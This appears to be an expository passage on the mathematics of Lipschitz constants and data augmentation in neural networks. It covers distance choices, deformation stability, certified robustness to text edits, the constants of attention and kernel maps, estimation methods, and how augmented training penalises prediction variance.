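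The same choice of distance arises in the theory of generalisation. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) define the diameter of a set of augmentations as the largest average distance that they move any input. For the random shift above, the diameter is 16 in pixel distance and 0.5 in columns. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the augmented and original data distributions is at most L_pΔ/c, where Δ is the diameter, L_p limits how fast the probability density of the data changes between transformed versions of an input, and c is the lowest density after augmentation. A distance that shrinks Δ tightens the bound only if L_p does not grow in proportion, and nobody knows the density of natural photographs well enough to check this.

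### Distance in the augmentation's own parameter

A rotation has one parameter, its angle, so one can measure how far the features move for each degree of rotation rather than how far they move when the pixels move. Morisset and colleagues use this idea in a proposition about augmentations of the form t = τ(x, η), where η is a random vector of parameters.

The bound relies on two assumptions. First, for every input x, changing the parameters from η to η′ moves the features by at most L_x‖η − η′‖. Second, η is Lipschitz concentrated, meaning that every 1-Lipschitz function of η has tails no heavier than those of a standard Gaussian. Independent Gaussian parameters with variance 1 satisfy the second assumption. If the augmentation also changes the label, the label must be Lipschitz in η as well.

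The conclusion concerns Σ, the covariance matrix of the features over the copies of one input. Average Σ over n training inputs, and let p be the number of features. The variance of this average matrix from one training set to the next, summed over its entries, is at most c(p/n)L_x⁴, where c is a universal constant. Morisset and colleagues want this stability for their formula for the test error. The bound on prediction variance is a step in the proof:

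Var[w·φ(t)] ≤ c ‖w‖² L_x².

Suppose that the angle has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, that the features move by at most 0.02 per degree, and that ‖w‖ = 2. The standard deviation of the score is then at most 2 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.2, however many pixels the picture has. With a single parameter, the half-difference rule gives this bound for any distribution of angles with that standard deviation. The concentration assumption matters with many parameters, because it keeps the bound from growing with their number.

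The figure of 0.02 per degree is hard to justify. The composition rule bounds L_x by L times the speed at which the pixels change, which brings back the original problem. If the stripes slide gradually over one pixel, with neighbouring columns blending into each other, the picture changes at a rate of 32 per pixel of shift, so L = 1 only guarantees L_x ≤ 32. A tighter bound requires examining how φ responds to the shift itself. With one parameter, this is feasible for a given photograph, because one can compute the features at many closely spaced angles. But the proposition requires the limit to hold for every input, including untested ones, and sometimes no such limit exists. For example, if the features are the raw pixels, doubling a picture's contrast doubles the speed at which a rotation changes them, so no finite L_x covers pictures of unlimited contrast.

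Some augmentations are not Lipschitz in their parameters at all. A random mask draws a number for each pixel and keeps the pixel if the number is below a threshold, so an arbitrarily small change in the number can erase the pixel. Morisset and colleagues therefore calculate the covariance for salt-and-pepper noise directly. If each pixel survives with probability m and otherwise becomes independent noise with variance s², a linear score on raw pixels has variance

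(1 − m) × Σᵢ wᵢ² (m xᵢ² + s²).

A pipeline that chooses at random between cropping and rotating has a similar jump where the choice switches. For a mirror flip, which is either on or off, L_x is the distance between the features of the photograph and those of its mirror image, so the new distance has no advantage over measuring the feature distance directly.

### Distance between the closest copies

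Two photographs of dogs against different backgrounds are far apart in pixel space, but crops of the two heads may be close. *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory on this observation. Contrastive learning trains a feature map without labels, by pulling together the features of augmented copies of the same photograph and usually pushing apart those of different photographs. The theory addresses why this training also brings together the features of different photographs of the same class.

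The augmented distance between two photographs is the smallest pixel distance between any augmented copy of one and any augmented copy of the other. A set of augmentations is a (σ, δ)-augmentation if every class has a main part that contains at least a fraction σ of the class and in which any two photographs have an augmented distance of at most δ. If shifts are among the augmentations, a photograph of stripes and its shifted version have an augmented distance of 0, because each is an augmented copy of the other.

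A Lipschitz feature map clusters the features of photographs whose augmented copies are close. Suppose that the features of any two copies of the same photograph are at most ε apart. The first dog photograph's features are then within ε of its crop's features, which are within Lδ of the other crop's features, which are within ε of the second photograph's features. The two photographs' features are therefore at most Lδ + 2ε apart. L multiplies only the distance between the two crops, which are the closest copies. A photograph may be far from its own crop, but ε bounds the distance between their features, and training is meant to reduce ε.

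The theorem assumes that all features have length r and assigns each photograph to the class whose mean feature vector is nearest. This rule is a linear classifier with an added constant for each class. Let R be the share of photographs with some pair of copies more than ε apart, p_min the share of the smallest class, and

ρ = 2(1 − σ) + R/p_min + σ(Lδ + 2ε)/r.

Let μ_k be the mean feature vector of class k over all its copies, and let Δ be 1 − ‖μ‖²/r² for the shortest of these vectors. If every two classes j and k satisfy

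μ_j·μ_k < r² (1 − ρ − √(2ρ) − Δ/2),

then the share of errors is at most (1 − σ) + R.

This condition is demanding. Even if the class means are at right angles and have the full length r, ρ must be below about 0.27. At least 87 per cent of each class must then lie in its main part, and Lδ + 2ε must be below about 0.27r even if the main part is the whole class. Reducing L is not an easy way to meet the condition, because the features have a fixed length and must still separate the classes. Two pictures whose features are at right angles must be at least √2 r/L apart in pixels, so a smaller L requires pictures of different classes to be further apart.

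A second theorem uses L to bound R. Training controls the average squared distance between the features of two copies, whereas R depends on the worst pair. If the augmentation changes the pixels at a limited rate as its parameters vary, and the feature map is Lipschitz, then a pair whose features are very far apart must have nearby pairs whose features are also far apart, so a low average implies a small R. The constants are enormous, however. For a shift of the stripes by up to one pixel, with L = 1, features of length 1 and ε = 0.1, the average squared distance would have to be around 10⁻¹⁸ for the theorem to limit R to 10 per cent. The theorems show which quantities matter, but they do not give usable error rates here.

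To test the role of the augmentations, Huang, Yi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four contrastive or related methods, removing one transformation at a time. With SimCLR, accuracy was 89.8 per cent with all five transformations and 62.7 per cent with cropping alone. The largest single drop, from 83.5 to 63.2 per cent, came from removing random conversion to greyscale. They also estimated 1 − σ for all ten pairs of transformations and found that it rose and fell with the error rate. Both were lowest for cropping combined with colour distortion. These results support the measure of closeness, but they do not test L, because the experiments did not vary it independently.

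Adding transformations can only reduce the augmented distance, so minimising δ alone would mean augmenting without limit. The theory excludes the harmful cases by assuming that photographs from different classes never share an augmented copy. That assumption can fail in practice. A crop may contain only the grass behind a dog or a horse, and Bouyahia and colleagues mention that a rotation can turn a handwritten 6 into a 9.

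### Distance as the size of a deformation

A shift moves every point of a picture equally, whereas a stretch moves some points further than others. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, used this difference to define a distance. Let a deformation move each point u by τ(u), and write x_τ for the deformed picture. A shift-invariant feature map φ is Lipschitz to deformations if, for pictures of limited extent, a constant C satisfies

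‖φ(x) − φ(x_τ)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ (sup|∇τ| + sup|Hτ|).

Here ∇τ contains the first derivatives of the displacement and Hτ the second derivatives. A uniform shift has zero derivatives, so the right-hand side is 0 for the stripes, compared with 32L in pixel space. A 5-degree rotation has |∇τ| of about 0.09 and zero second derivatives, regardless of how fine the picture's detail is. For random deformations, the prediction variance is at most ‖w‖²C²‖x‖² times the mean square of the bracket.

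Shift invariance alone does not ensure this. Shifting a signal leaves the magnitudes of its Fourier transform, which record how much of each frequency it contains, unchanged. But speeding up a recording by 1 per cent moves a 100 Hz tone by 1 Hz and a 10,000 Hz tone by 100 Hz. Mallat shows that the resulting change in the Fourier magnitudes grows in proportion to the frequency, so no single C is large enough for all signals.

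His solution, the scattering transform, begins with wavelets, short localised waves that divide the frequencies into bands. The bands are wider at high frequencies, so a 1 per cent change moves a tone by only a small part of its band. Wavelet outputs still move when the picture moves, and averaging them over the picture gives zero because they oscillate around zero. The transform therefore takes their absolute values before averaging. To recover the detail that averaging removes, it applies wavelets to the absolute values, takes the absolute values of the results, and so on. The result resembles a convolutional network with fixed filters.

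Mallat proved that the transform is stable to smooth deformations and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in ordinary signal distance, so the same feature map has guarantees for both noise and small distortions. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) also concludes that small deformations act almost linearly on the features. A linear predictor can therefore be insensitive to a deformation if its weights are at right angles to the resulting change in the features.

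The theorem doesn't specify the constant C, and the features are only approximately invariant to shifts if the averaging covers a window instead of the whole picture. The theorem also applies only to smooth deformations, which exclude a crop that removes part of an object or a hand that covers it. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) proves stability when the signal is measured in a norm with exponent q between 1 and 2. It leaves the case q = 1 open, but says that stability probably fails there for general deformations.

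Alberto Bietti and Julien Mairal extended this kind of analysis in 2019 to a large class of convolutional networks with learned filters. They treat such a network as a linear predictor on a fixed, possibly infinite-dimensional feature map that is stable to deformations. The stability of the prediction then depends on the predictor's norm, as in the basic bound, but this norm is hard to compute exactly for a trained network.

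### Counting edits in text

The problem with the stripes also occurs in text. Deleting the first letter of "ababab" leaves "babab", in which every letter differs from the one at the same position in the original. But the Levenshtein distance between the two texts, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other, is only 1. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that Levenshtein distance satisfies all the axioms of a metric, so it can replace Euclidean distance in the Lipschitz condition.

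Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, were the first to calculate such a constant for convolutional text classifiers. The first layer of the classifier turns each character into a vector, so the later layers need a distance between sequences of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, which charges the length of a vector for inserting or deleting it and the distance between two vectors for replacing one with the other. The composition rule then works as before. The bound G on the change in the margin per edit is a product of these factors:

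- the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors;
- for each convolution, the sum of the norms of the matrices in its filter, because one changed character affects several neighbouring outputs;
- for the first layer, the largest length of a character's vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.

If one edit changes a text's margin by at most G and T(x) makes at most k random edits, every copy's margin is within kG of the original's, so the variance of the margin across copies is at most k²G². For example, when G = 1, a text with a margin of 2.5 keeps its label under any two edits.

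Abad Rocamora and colleagues train networks with G at most 1 by dividing the output of each layer by its constant. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four topics, they certified that 38.8 per cent of test texts are classified correctly under any single edit, and 13.9 per cent under any two. The check takes one run of the network and was four to seven orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods across their experiments. These accuracies are still low, since the four topics are equally common in the test set and a classifier that always gives the same topic has a certified accuracy of 25 per cent for any number of edits.

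Unlike the previous constants, this one is easy to check, because G follows directly from the weights. The distance suits typing errors but may not reflect meaning. Replacing one letter changes "now" to "not", while replacing a word with a synonym may take ten edits. The method also covers only convolutional classifiers, and most current language models have a different architecture.

### A curve instead of a constant

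A Lipschitz constant allows the output to change in proportion to the distance, however large the distance is. The modulus of continuity ω(s) is instead the largest change in the output between any two inputs at most s apart. If it never exceeds Ls, the function is Lipschitz with constant L. Using it in the variance proof gives

Var[w·φ(t)] ≤ ½ ‖w‖² E[ω(‖t − t′‖)²].

*Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) gives two examples in which the modulus of continuity is more informative than a Lipschitz constant. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has no Lipschitz constant because it is infinitely steep at 0. Its modulus for inputs a distance s apart is √s, so inputs 0.01 apart have outputs at most 0.1 apart. The function tanh has Lipschitz constant 1, which gives a bound of 200 on the change in output between −100 and 100, but the output never changes by more than 2.

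The second example is relevant to large augmentations. If all features have length 1, no two feature vectors are more than 2 apart, so the standard deviation of the score under the random shift of the stripes is at most ‖w‖ instead of 16‖w‖L. But this bound uses only the total range of the features. All pictures lie within 32 of the stripes, so ω(32) is at least as large as the change in features from the stripes to any other picture, and it cannot show that φ changes little under shifts. Using the curve ω can tighten the bound for a given distance, but it does not fix a poorly chosen distance.

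Dölz and colleagues estimate the curve from data, without access to the network's weights, by taking the largest output difference among sampled pairs of inputs at most s apart. For a one-layer network on California house prices, the estimated Lipschitz constant was 1.11 and the exact one 1.12. On the same data, networks that fitted well had curves close to that of the data, while the outputs of underfitting networks hardly varied at any distance.

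The estimate can only be too low, since an untested pair may differ more. Dölz and colleagues prove that if every possible input lies within r/2 of a sample, the error is at most 3ω(r) for distances s of at least r. The noise above has a typical length of 3.2, and placing a sample within that distance of every possible 32 by 32 pixel greyscale picture would take more than 10³⁹⁴ samples. On images, the estimated curve is therefore useful for comparing networks but cannot serve as a guarantee.

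## Whether trained networks are Lipschitz, and with what constant

The bounds on prediction variance assume that the feature map φ has a known, finite Lipschitz constant L. Most image networks have a finite constant, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and estimates for a single network can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

### Architectures with a finite constant

By the composition rule, a network has a finite constant if every layer does. Linear layers, including convolutions, have finite constants, and so do the common activation functions. For example, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13. Earlier papers had given the constants of the sigmoid and the softmax as 1. Luo and colleagues correct these to 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1.

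Each block of a residual network adds its input x to a function g(x), so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of g. If g has constant 1 in every block, sixteen blocks could together stretch a difference by a factor of up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which is large but finite. Brau and colleagues conclude that every feed-forward network built from standard layers is Lipschitz, except those that use attention.

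### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

Self-attention is the central operation of transformers, the architecture of most language models and many image models. It takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, which represent pieces of text or patches of an image, and each of its outputs is a weighted average of them. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the tokens can be arbitrarily large.

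The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is then

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a xᵢ xⱼ),

where a is a non-zero number that depends on the learned weights. The argument has four steps:

1. If xᵢ = 0, every product a xᵢ xⱼ is 0. All N weights are then equal, and the output is the plain mean of the tokens.
2. If xᵢ moves slightly away from 0, the weights shift between the other tokens, and they shift faster the larger those tokens are. The output averages these same tokens, so their size counts twice.
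3. The derivative of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ at 0 is therefore aV + 1/N, where V is the variance of the N tokens.
4. V has no upper limit, so neither does the Jacobian, and no L is large enough for all inputs.

For example, with a = 1 and the tokens 0, 10 and −10, V is 66.7 and the slope is 67. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its output by about 0.67. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100 instead, the slope is about 6,667.

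Bounded inputs avoid the problem. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, a 2025 paper, points out that the set of possible inputs is finite in practice, and therefore bounded. If all pixels lie between black and white, the tokens are bounded at every layer too, so a vision transformer is Lipschitz on the set of valid pictures. But the constant now depends on the size of the tokens. Luo and colleagues cite a bound that Castin and colleagues proved in 2024 for n tokens in a ball of radius r:

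L ≤ √3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

Here A is the matrix in the dot products, and W_V is the matrix that multiplies the tokens before the averaging. If both have norm 1, the bound for 100 tokens and r = 10 is about 3,500, and doubling r roughly quadruples it. The bound covers a single attention operation, and transformers apply many in sequence.

The choice of augmentation therefore matters for transformers. Gaussian noise can push a pixel to any value, so there may be no finite L that covers all the noisy copies. Clipping the copies to the valid range restores a finite constant. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention based on distances between tokens, which has a finite constant on all inputs.

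### Kernel feature maps

Kernel methods use feature maps that can have infinitely many features. They never compute the features themselves, only their dot products k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), which are the values of the kernel. The prediction is still w·φ(x), and its Lipschitz constant is still at most ‖w‖L. The kernel also gives the distance between two feature vectors:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y).

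Let s be the distance between x and y. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ²s²/2), the squared distance between their features is 2 − 2exp(−γ²s²/2), which is at most γ²s² and very close to it when s is small. The features are therefore at most γs apart, and L = γ. For the Laplace kernel exp(−s), the squared distance is about 2s when s is small, so the features are about √(2s) apart. Inputs 0.0001 apart have features about 0.014 apart, which is about 141 times as far. This ratio grows without limit as s shrinks, so the feature map is not Lipschitz.

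*Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for continuous kernels that depend only on x − y. Such a kernel is an average of cosine waves over some distribution of frequencies. Its feature map is Lipschitz if and only if this distribution has a finite second moment, so high frequencies must be rare enough. The Gaussian kernel meets the condition. The Matérn kernels, a family common in statistics, meet it only if their smoothness parameter ν is greater than 1, so the Laplace kernel, which is the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, does not.

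A feature map that is not Lipschitz can still have a variance bound. For the Laplace kernel, the modulus-of-continuity version of the proof gives Var[w·φ(t)] ≤ ‖w‖² E‖t − t′‖. This bound is much weaker than the Lipschitz bound for small changes, because it scales with the mean distance between copies rather than the mean squared distance.

Reverdi and colleagues also calculate the exact Lipschitz constant for a layer of infinitely many ReLU neurons with random Gaussian weights of standard deviation γ. It is γ/√2, which is smaller than the usual layer-by-layer bound of γ because, on average, only half the neurons are active at any input. Simulations with one-dimensional inputs suggest that the constants of finite random layers converge to the infinite-width value, but the question remains open.

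### Estimating the constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so every known algorithm can become impractically slow as the network grows. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the constant well in general. Researchers therefore bound the constant or estimate it from samples.

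A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how the methods differ:

f(x) = ReLU(4x) − ReLU(3x).

For positive x this equals 4x − 3x = x, and for negative x it is 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding a bias of −3 to the second neuron gives

g(x) = ReLU(4x) − ReLU(3x − 3).

Between 0 and 1 only the first neuron of g is active, so the slope there is 4, which is also the true constant.

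| Method | Result for f (true constant 1) | Result for g (true constant 4) | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 7.07 | 7.07 | Too high |
| Semidefinite program | 4 | 4 | Too high |
| Local bound for x between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1 | 1 | Too high for that region |
| Largest slope at x = −1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | Too low |

**Product of layer norms.** The weights into the hidden neurons, 4 and 3, have norm 5, and the weights out of them, 1 and −1, have norm √2, so the product is 7.07. This method takes very little compute, since it needs only one spectral norm per layer, which a short iteration can approximate. The product is too high here because it doesn't account for the two neurons partly cancelling.

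The product also depends on how the network is written. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that every ReLU network has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large product. They give the example of ReLU(−1000 × ReLU(1000x)), which is 0 for every x but has a product of one million.

The overestimate grows with depth. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if the most-stretched directions of successive wide layers were random and independent, the product for K layers would be about π^(K−1) times the true constant, or roughly 30,000 times for ten layers. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so this estimate is only a rough guide. Kuang and colleagues cite published overestimates ranging from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

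LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. It uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by Δv, its output changes in the same direction by some Δz that is no larger in size, so Δz² ≤ ΔvΔz. LipSDP finds the smallest bound L that can be proved from a weighted sum of these inequalities, one for each neuron.

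In the example, the outputs of both neurons change in the same direction and the network subtracts one from the other. The result changes most when the first neuron responds fully and the second not at all, which gives a constant of 4. This is exact for g but four times too high for f. The program does not include the biases, so its answer must hold for any biases. Kuang and colleagues built networks with a hidden layer of d neurons in which changing only the biases raises the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to d. The overestimate can therefore grow with the width of each layer and multiply with depth.

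Semidefinite programs also require a lot of computation. In the version that ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) use for training in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, the computation for this step grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Faster methods split the problem up. ECLipsE solves a series of small problems, so its computation grows only linearly with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

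Kuang and colleagues compared the methods on a three-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The product gave a bound of 26.78, and ECLipsE lowered the bound to 17.88 in just under five minutes. Searching for the best rescaling of the neurons lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is more than half of ECLipsE's improvement.

**Local bounds.** Near a particular input, many neurons are always on or always off. Local methods calculate the range of each neuron's input over a region and use it to narrow the possible slopes. Between 1.5 and 2.5, both neurons in the example are always on, so the slope is exactly 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines this idea with semidefinite programs. The amount of computation again grows linearly with depth, and for very small regions the bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the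 centre.

A local bound requires a new calculation for every photograph, and it loosens as the region grows and more neurons can switch on or off. To bound prediction variance, the region has to contain the augmented copies, which are typically about 5.5 away from the original in the earlier 32-by-32 example.

**Gradient sampling.** The largest Jacobian norm among sampled inputs is a lower bound on the true constant. At −1, 2 and 3, the slopes of g are 0, 1 and 1, so this sample misses the steep section between 0 and 1. The CLEVER method fits a statistical distribution to the largest sampled gradients near an input and extrapolates to the maximum. This estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't a guaranteed bound.

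Sampling can also require a lot of computation. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, calculate that using all of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would require about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Computing them would take almost as much computation as training the network once.

### Measured gaps between the bounds

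Khromov and Singh tracked an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the product of layer norms, and a lower bound, the largest sampled Jacobian norm. They measured whole networks, including the linear head, so their figures correspond to ‖w‖L rather than L.

For a small network with two-dimensional inputs, the lower bound from the training points was 135.8 and the upper bound from the product was 389.1. A two-dimensional input space can be sampled densely, and a million points gave an estimate of 144.2, so the true constant was probably much closer to the lower bound. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the product was already about 10²⁷ before training. During training on ImageNet, the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

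Khromov and Singh also looked for inputs with larger Jacobian norms than the training photographs. For ResNet-18, a smaller network, they took the 1,000 photographs with the largest norms and computed the norms at a million mixtures of them. The norms were larger than on the training set, but by less than a factor of 2. Adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10 pictures raised the lower bound only slightly. Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is close to the effective constant, the largest Jacobian norm on and near realistic inputs.

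This is reasonable evidence, but a search in 150,528 dimensions can easily miss a narrow steep region. The effective constant is more relevant to prediction variance than the global one. However, mixtures of photographs look quite different from heavily noised copies, so they are weak evidence about how the network behaves on those copies.

### How the constant changes with training and width

Training usually increases a network's Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected ReLU networks on a small one-dimensional version of the handwritten-digits task. With hidden layers of 256 neurons, the lower bound on the constant grew 63-fold from initialisation to convergence and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. One possible cause is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Once a classifier fits its training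 data, this loss keeps falling as the classifier's scores grow. However, the constant also rose under squared error, which does not keep falling as scores grow.

Some of this growth may be harmless, because a larger constant makes labels less steady only if it grows faster than the margins.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* models how the product of spectral norms changes under stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. The average update can raise or lower a layer's spectral norm. The randomness of the batches pushes the norm up, because the spectral norm is a convex function of the weights, and random changes with mean zero raise a convex function on average. Near convergence, the average update fades but the upward push remains, so the thesis derives unbounded growth. Khromov and Singh instead saw both bounds level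 off late in training. This might be because the randomness also fades once a network fits all its training examples.

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Both bounds on the Lipschitz constant rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as the networks became wider. The test loss followed the same pattern, which is called double descent. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports a similar peak in the upper bound for convolutional networks and ResNets. Khromov and Singh suggest that explicit Lipschitz penalties may have had relatively little practical impact partly because very wide networks already become smoother without them.

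Wrong labels can raise or lower the Lipschitz constant. When Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the lower bound rose as the networks fit the errors, then fell once there were too many to memorise. With completely random labels, a network that cannot memorise them does best by giving the same prediction everywhere, which makes its Lipschitz constant 0. Luo and colleagues report that more label noise lowers the upper bound because it weakens the average update. This agrees with the fall that Khromov and Singh found, but not with the initial rise.

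### What a loose constant does to the variance bound

The variance bound still holds if L is overestimated, because the right-hand side only gets larger. But it grows with the square of the overestimate and soon becomes useless. In the earlier 32-by-32 example with Gaussian noise, the exact constant implies that at most about 4 in a million noisy copies change their label. This limit rises to 0.4 per cent if the estimate of L is 1.5 times too high, and to 88 per cent if it is 10 times too high.

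The product of ResNet-50's layer norms is 10²⁷ or more, so even a margin of 10 would give a useful bound only for noise with a standard deviation below about 10⁻²⁶. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph are 1/255 apart, so the bound covers no noise that could matter in practice. The network may still be very steady under noise, but the bound doesn't show it.

A sampled lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L cannot replace the product, because the inequality might then be false. But it can show that a better upper bound would not help. In Khromov and Singh's two-dimensional example, L is at least 135.8, so with noise of 0.1 the bound on the standard deviation of the scores is at least about 13.6, however L is estimated. If the margins are smaller than that, a useful answer requires a different network or a direct measurement of the variance.

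These overestimates come from networks trained without any limit on the product. Kuang and colleagues found that classifiers trained with a direct limit on the product and a suitable activation function can fit the data better than classifiers built with more elaborate bounds.

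## How training on augmented data penalises prediction variance

Ordinary training does not limit a network's Lipschitz constant, but it usually includes augmented copies of the training photographs. Training the network to give every copy of a photograph the same label also lowers the variance of its predictions across the copies, because the average loss over the copies includes this variance as a penalty. The penalty applies only to the changes that augmentation makes, whereas a Lipschitz constraint applies to every change to the input.

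### The loss on averaged features and the variance penalty

Dao and colleagues derive the penalty for a linear predictor w on a fixed feature map φ. For each training photograph x with label y, training on augmented data minimises the expected loss

E[ℓ(w·φ(t), y)], with t drawn from T(x),

where ℓ is a smooth convex loss, such as squared error. They expand ℓ as a Taylor series around the mean score w·ψ(x), where ψ(x) is the average feature vector over the copies. The expansion has three terms:

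1. The constant term is ℓ(w·ψ(x), y), the loss at the mean score.
2. The linear term is the slope of the loss times the score's deviation from its mean. It averages to zero over the copies.
3. The quadratic term is half the curvature of the loss, ℓ″, times the squared deviation. The average squared deviation is the prediction variance.

Therefore

E[ℓ(w·φ(t), y)] ≈ ℓ(w·ψ(x), y) + ½ ℓ″(w·ψ(x)) Var[w·φ(t)].

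The first part is the loss of a linear classifier on averaged features. The second part is the variance penalty, which is never negative because the loss is convex. For squared error and logistic loss, the curvature does not depend on the label, so neither does the penalty.

For the squared error (s − y)², the curvature is 2 and the formula is exact. In the two-pixel example, suppose the target for a dog is −1, which is also the mean score. The first part is then 0, and the expected loss equals the prediction variance, which is 0.25 for independent noise and 0.01 for a common shift in brightness.

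For logistic loss, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a cat. It is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. At a score of −1, p is 0.27, so independent noise adds a penalty of about 0.025 to a loss of 0.313. Multiplying the weights by 5 raises the variance from 0.25 to 6.25, but the expected loss falls from 0.34 to 0.07 because the mean score moves from −1 to −5. Training with this loss therefore discourages variance that is large relative to the margin, rather than all variance.

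The expansion is accurate only if the scores of the copies stay close together. With the larger weights, the quadratic term puts the penalty at 0.02, but the true value is about 0.065. Dao and colleagues also bound the error from dropping the penalty altogether. Suppose that the curvature of the loss lies between α and β, that the features of the copies have variance at most b in any direction (averaged over photographs), and that the averaged features have mean square at least c in every direction. If ŵ minimises the loss on averaged features and w* minimises the full augmented loss, then

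‖w* − ŵ‖² ≤ (βb / αc) ‖ŵ‖².

Averaging the features is therefore nearly enough when the copies vary little compared with the size of the averaged features.

The same argument works for data other than images. *RADE* (2026) applies it to graphs with randomly added and deleted edges, assuming that these edits leave each node's mean score unchanged. The first part is then the ordinary loss, and the edits add only the variance penalty.

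### Tests on handwritten digits and small photographs

To test the approximation, Dao and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They used rotations of up to 15 degrees, random crops and Gaussian blur. The feature map was either a fixed set of 10,000 random features that approximates a Gaussian kernel, or LeNet, a small convolutional network that learns its features. For each combination they trained five models: one on the augmented images, two on averaged features (with and without the variance penalty), and two on the original images (with and without the penalty). They then measured how much the other models' test predictions differed from those of the model trained on augmented images.

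The model with both averaged features and the variance penalty came closest. On MNIST, its disagreement was 6 to 9 times smaller than that of the model with the penalty alone, so averaging the features contributes a lot.

With LeNet, by contrast, the model trained on averaged features without the penalty behaved almost like one trained without augmentation. Dao and colleagues therefore suggested that the variance penalty may be the dominant effect when the features are learned, since training can then reduce the penalty by changing φ as well as w. In a separate experiment, training a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an augmentation made its features change less under that augmentation. The evidence that the penalty dominates is still limited, because it comes from one small network and the derivation assumes a fixed feature map.

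With fixed features, averaging alone can provide nearly all the accuracy gained from augmentation. In another test with random features, Dao and colleagues averaged the features over 16 rotations of each image, in both training and testing. Accuracy on rotated MNIST digits rose from 96.1 to 97.6 per cent. Ordinary augmentation reached the same accuracy, but training took 220 seconds, compared with 54 for averaging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 45.2 per cent with averaging, 45.3 with ordinary augmentation and 39.4 with neither.

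### Input noise and tangent propagation

Two older results follow from the same expansion when the augmentation makes only small changes. The first concerns independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel. A small change in the pixels changes the score by its gradient times that change, so the variance of the score is about σ² times the squared length of the gradient. Bishop (1995) proved in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that training with such noise is equivalent to training without it and adding a penalty on the squared gradient length. With several outputs, the penalty is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. For a linear model on raw pixels, it is σ²‖w‖², which is ordinary weight decay.

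Bishop expanded the loss around the clean input instead of the mean score, which adds a term containing second derivatives. This term accounts for how the noise shifts the mean output. It is the output error times the curvature of the network, so it has no lower bound, and minimising it directly could fail. Bishop showed that it vanishes at the minimum of the loss, up to higher powers of the noise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best output for each input is the average target for that input, so the errors cancel. They may not cancel if the network underfits or has few training examples.

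In *Tangent Prop* (1991), which predates Bishop's result, Simard, Victorri and colleagues proposed penalising the network's slope only along chosen transformations. For a rotation, they rotate a picture by a tiny angle, subtract the original and divide by the angle. This gives a tangent vector v, the rate at which each pixel changes. The penalty is the squared rate at which the network's output changes along v. If the angle is random with a small variance σ², the output's variance is about σ² times this penalty.

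In the two-pixel example, the tangent vector for brightness is (1, 1) and the gradient of the score is (3, −4). The score changes at a rate of 3 − 4 = −1, and with σ = 0.1 the variance is 0.01, as before.

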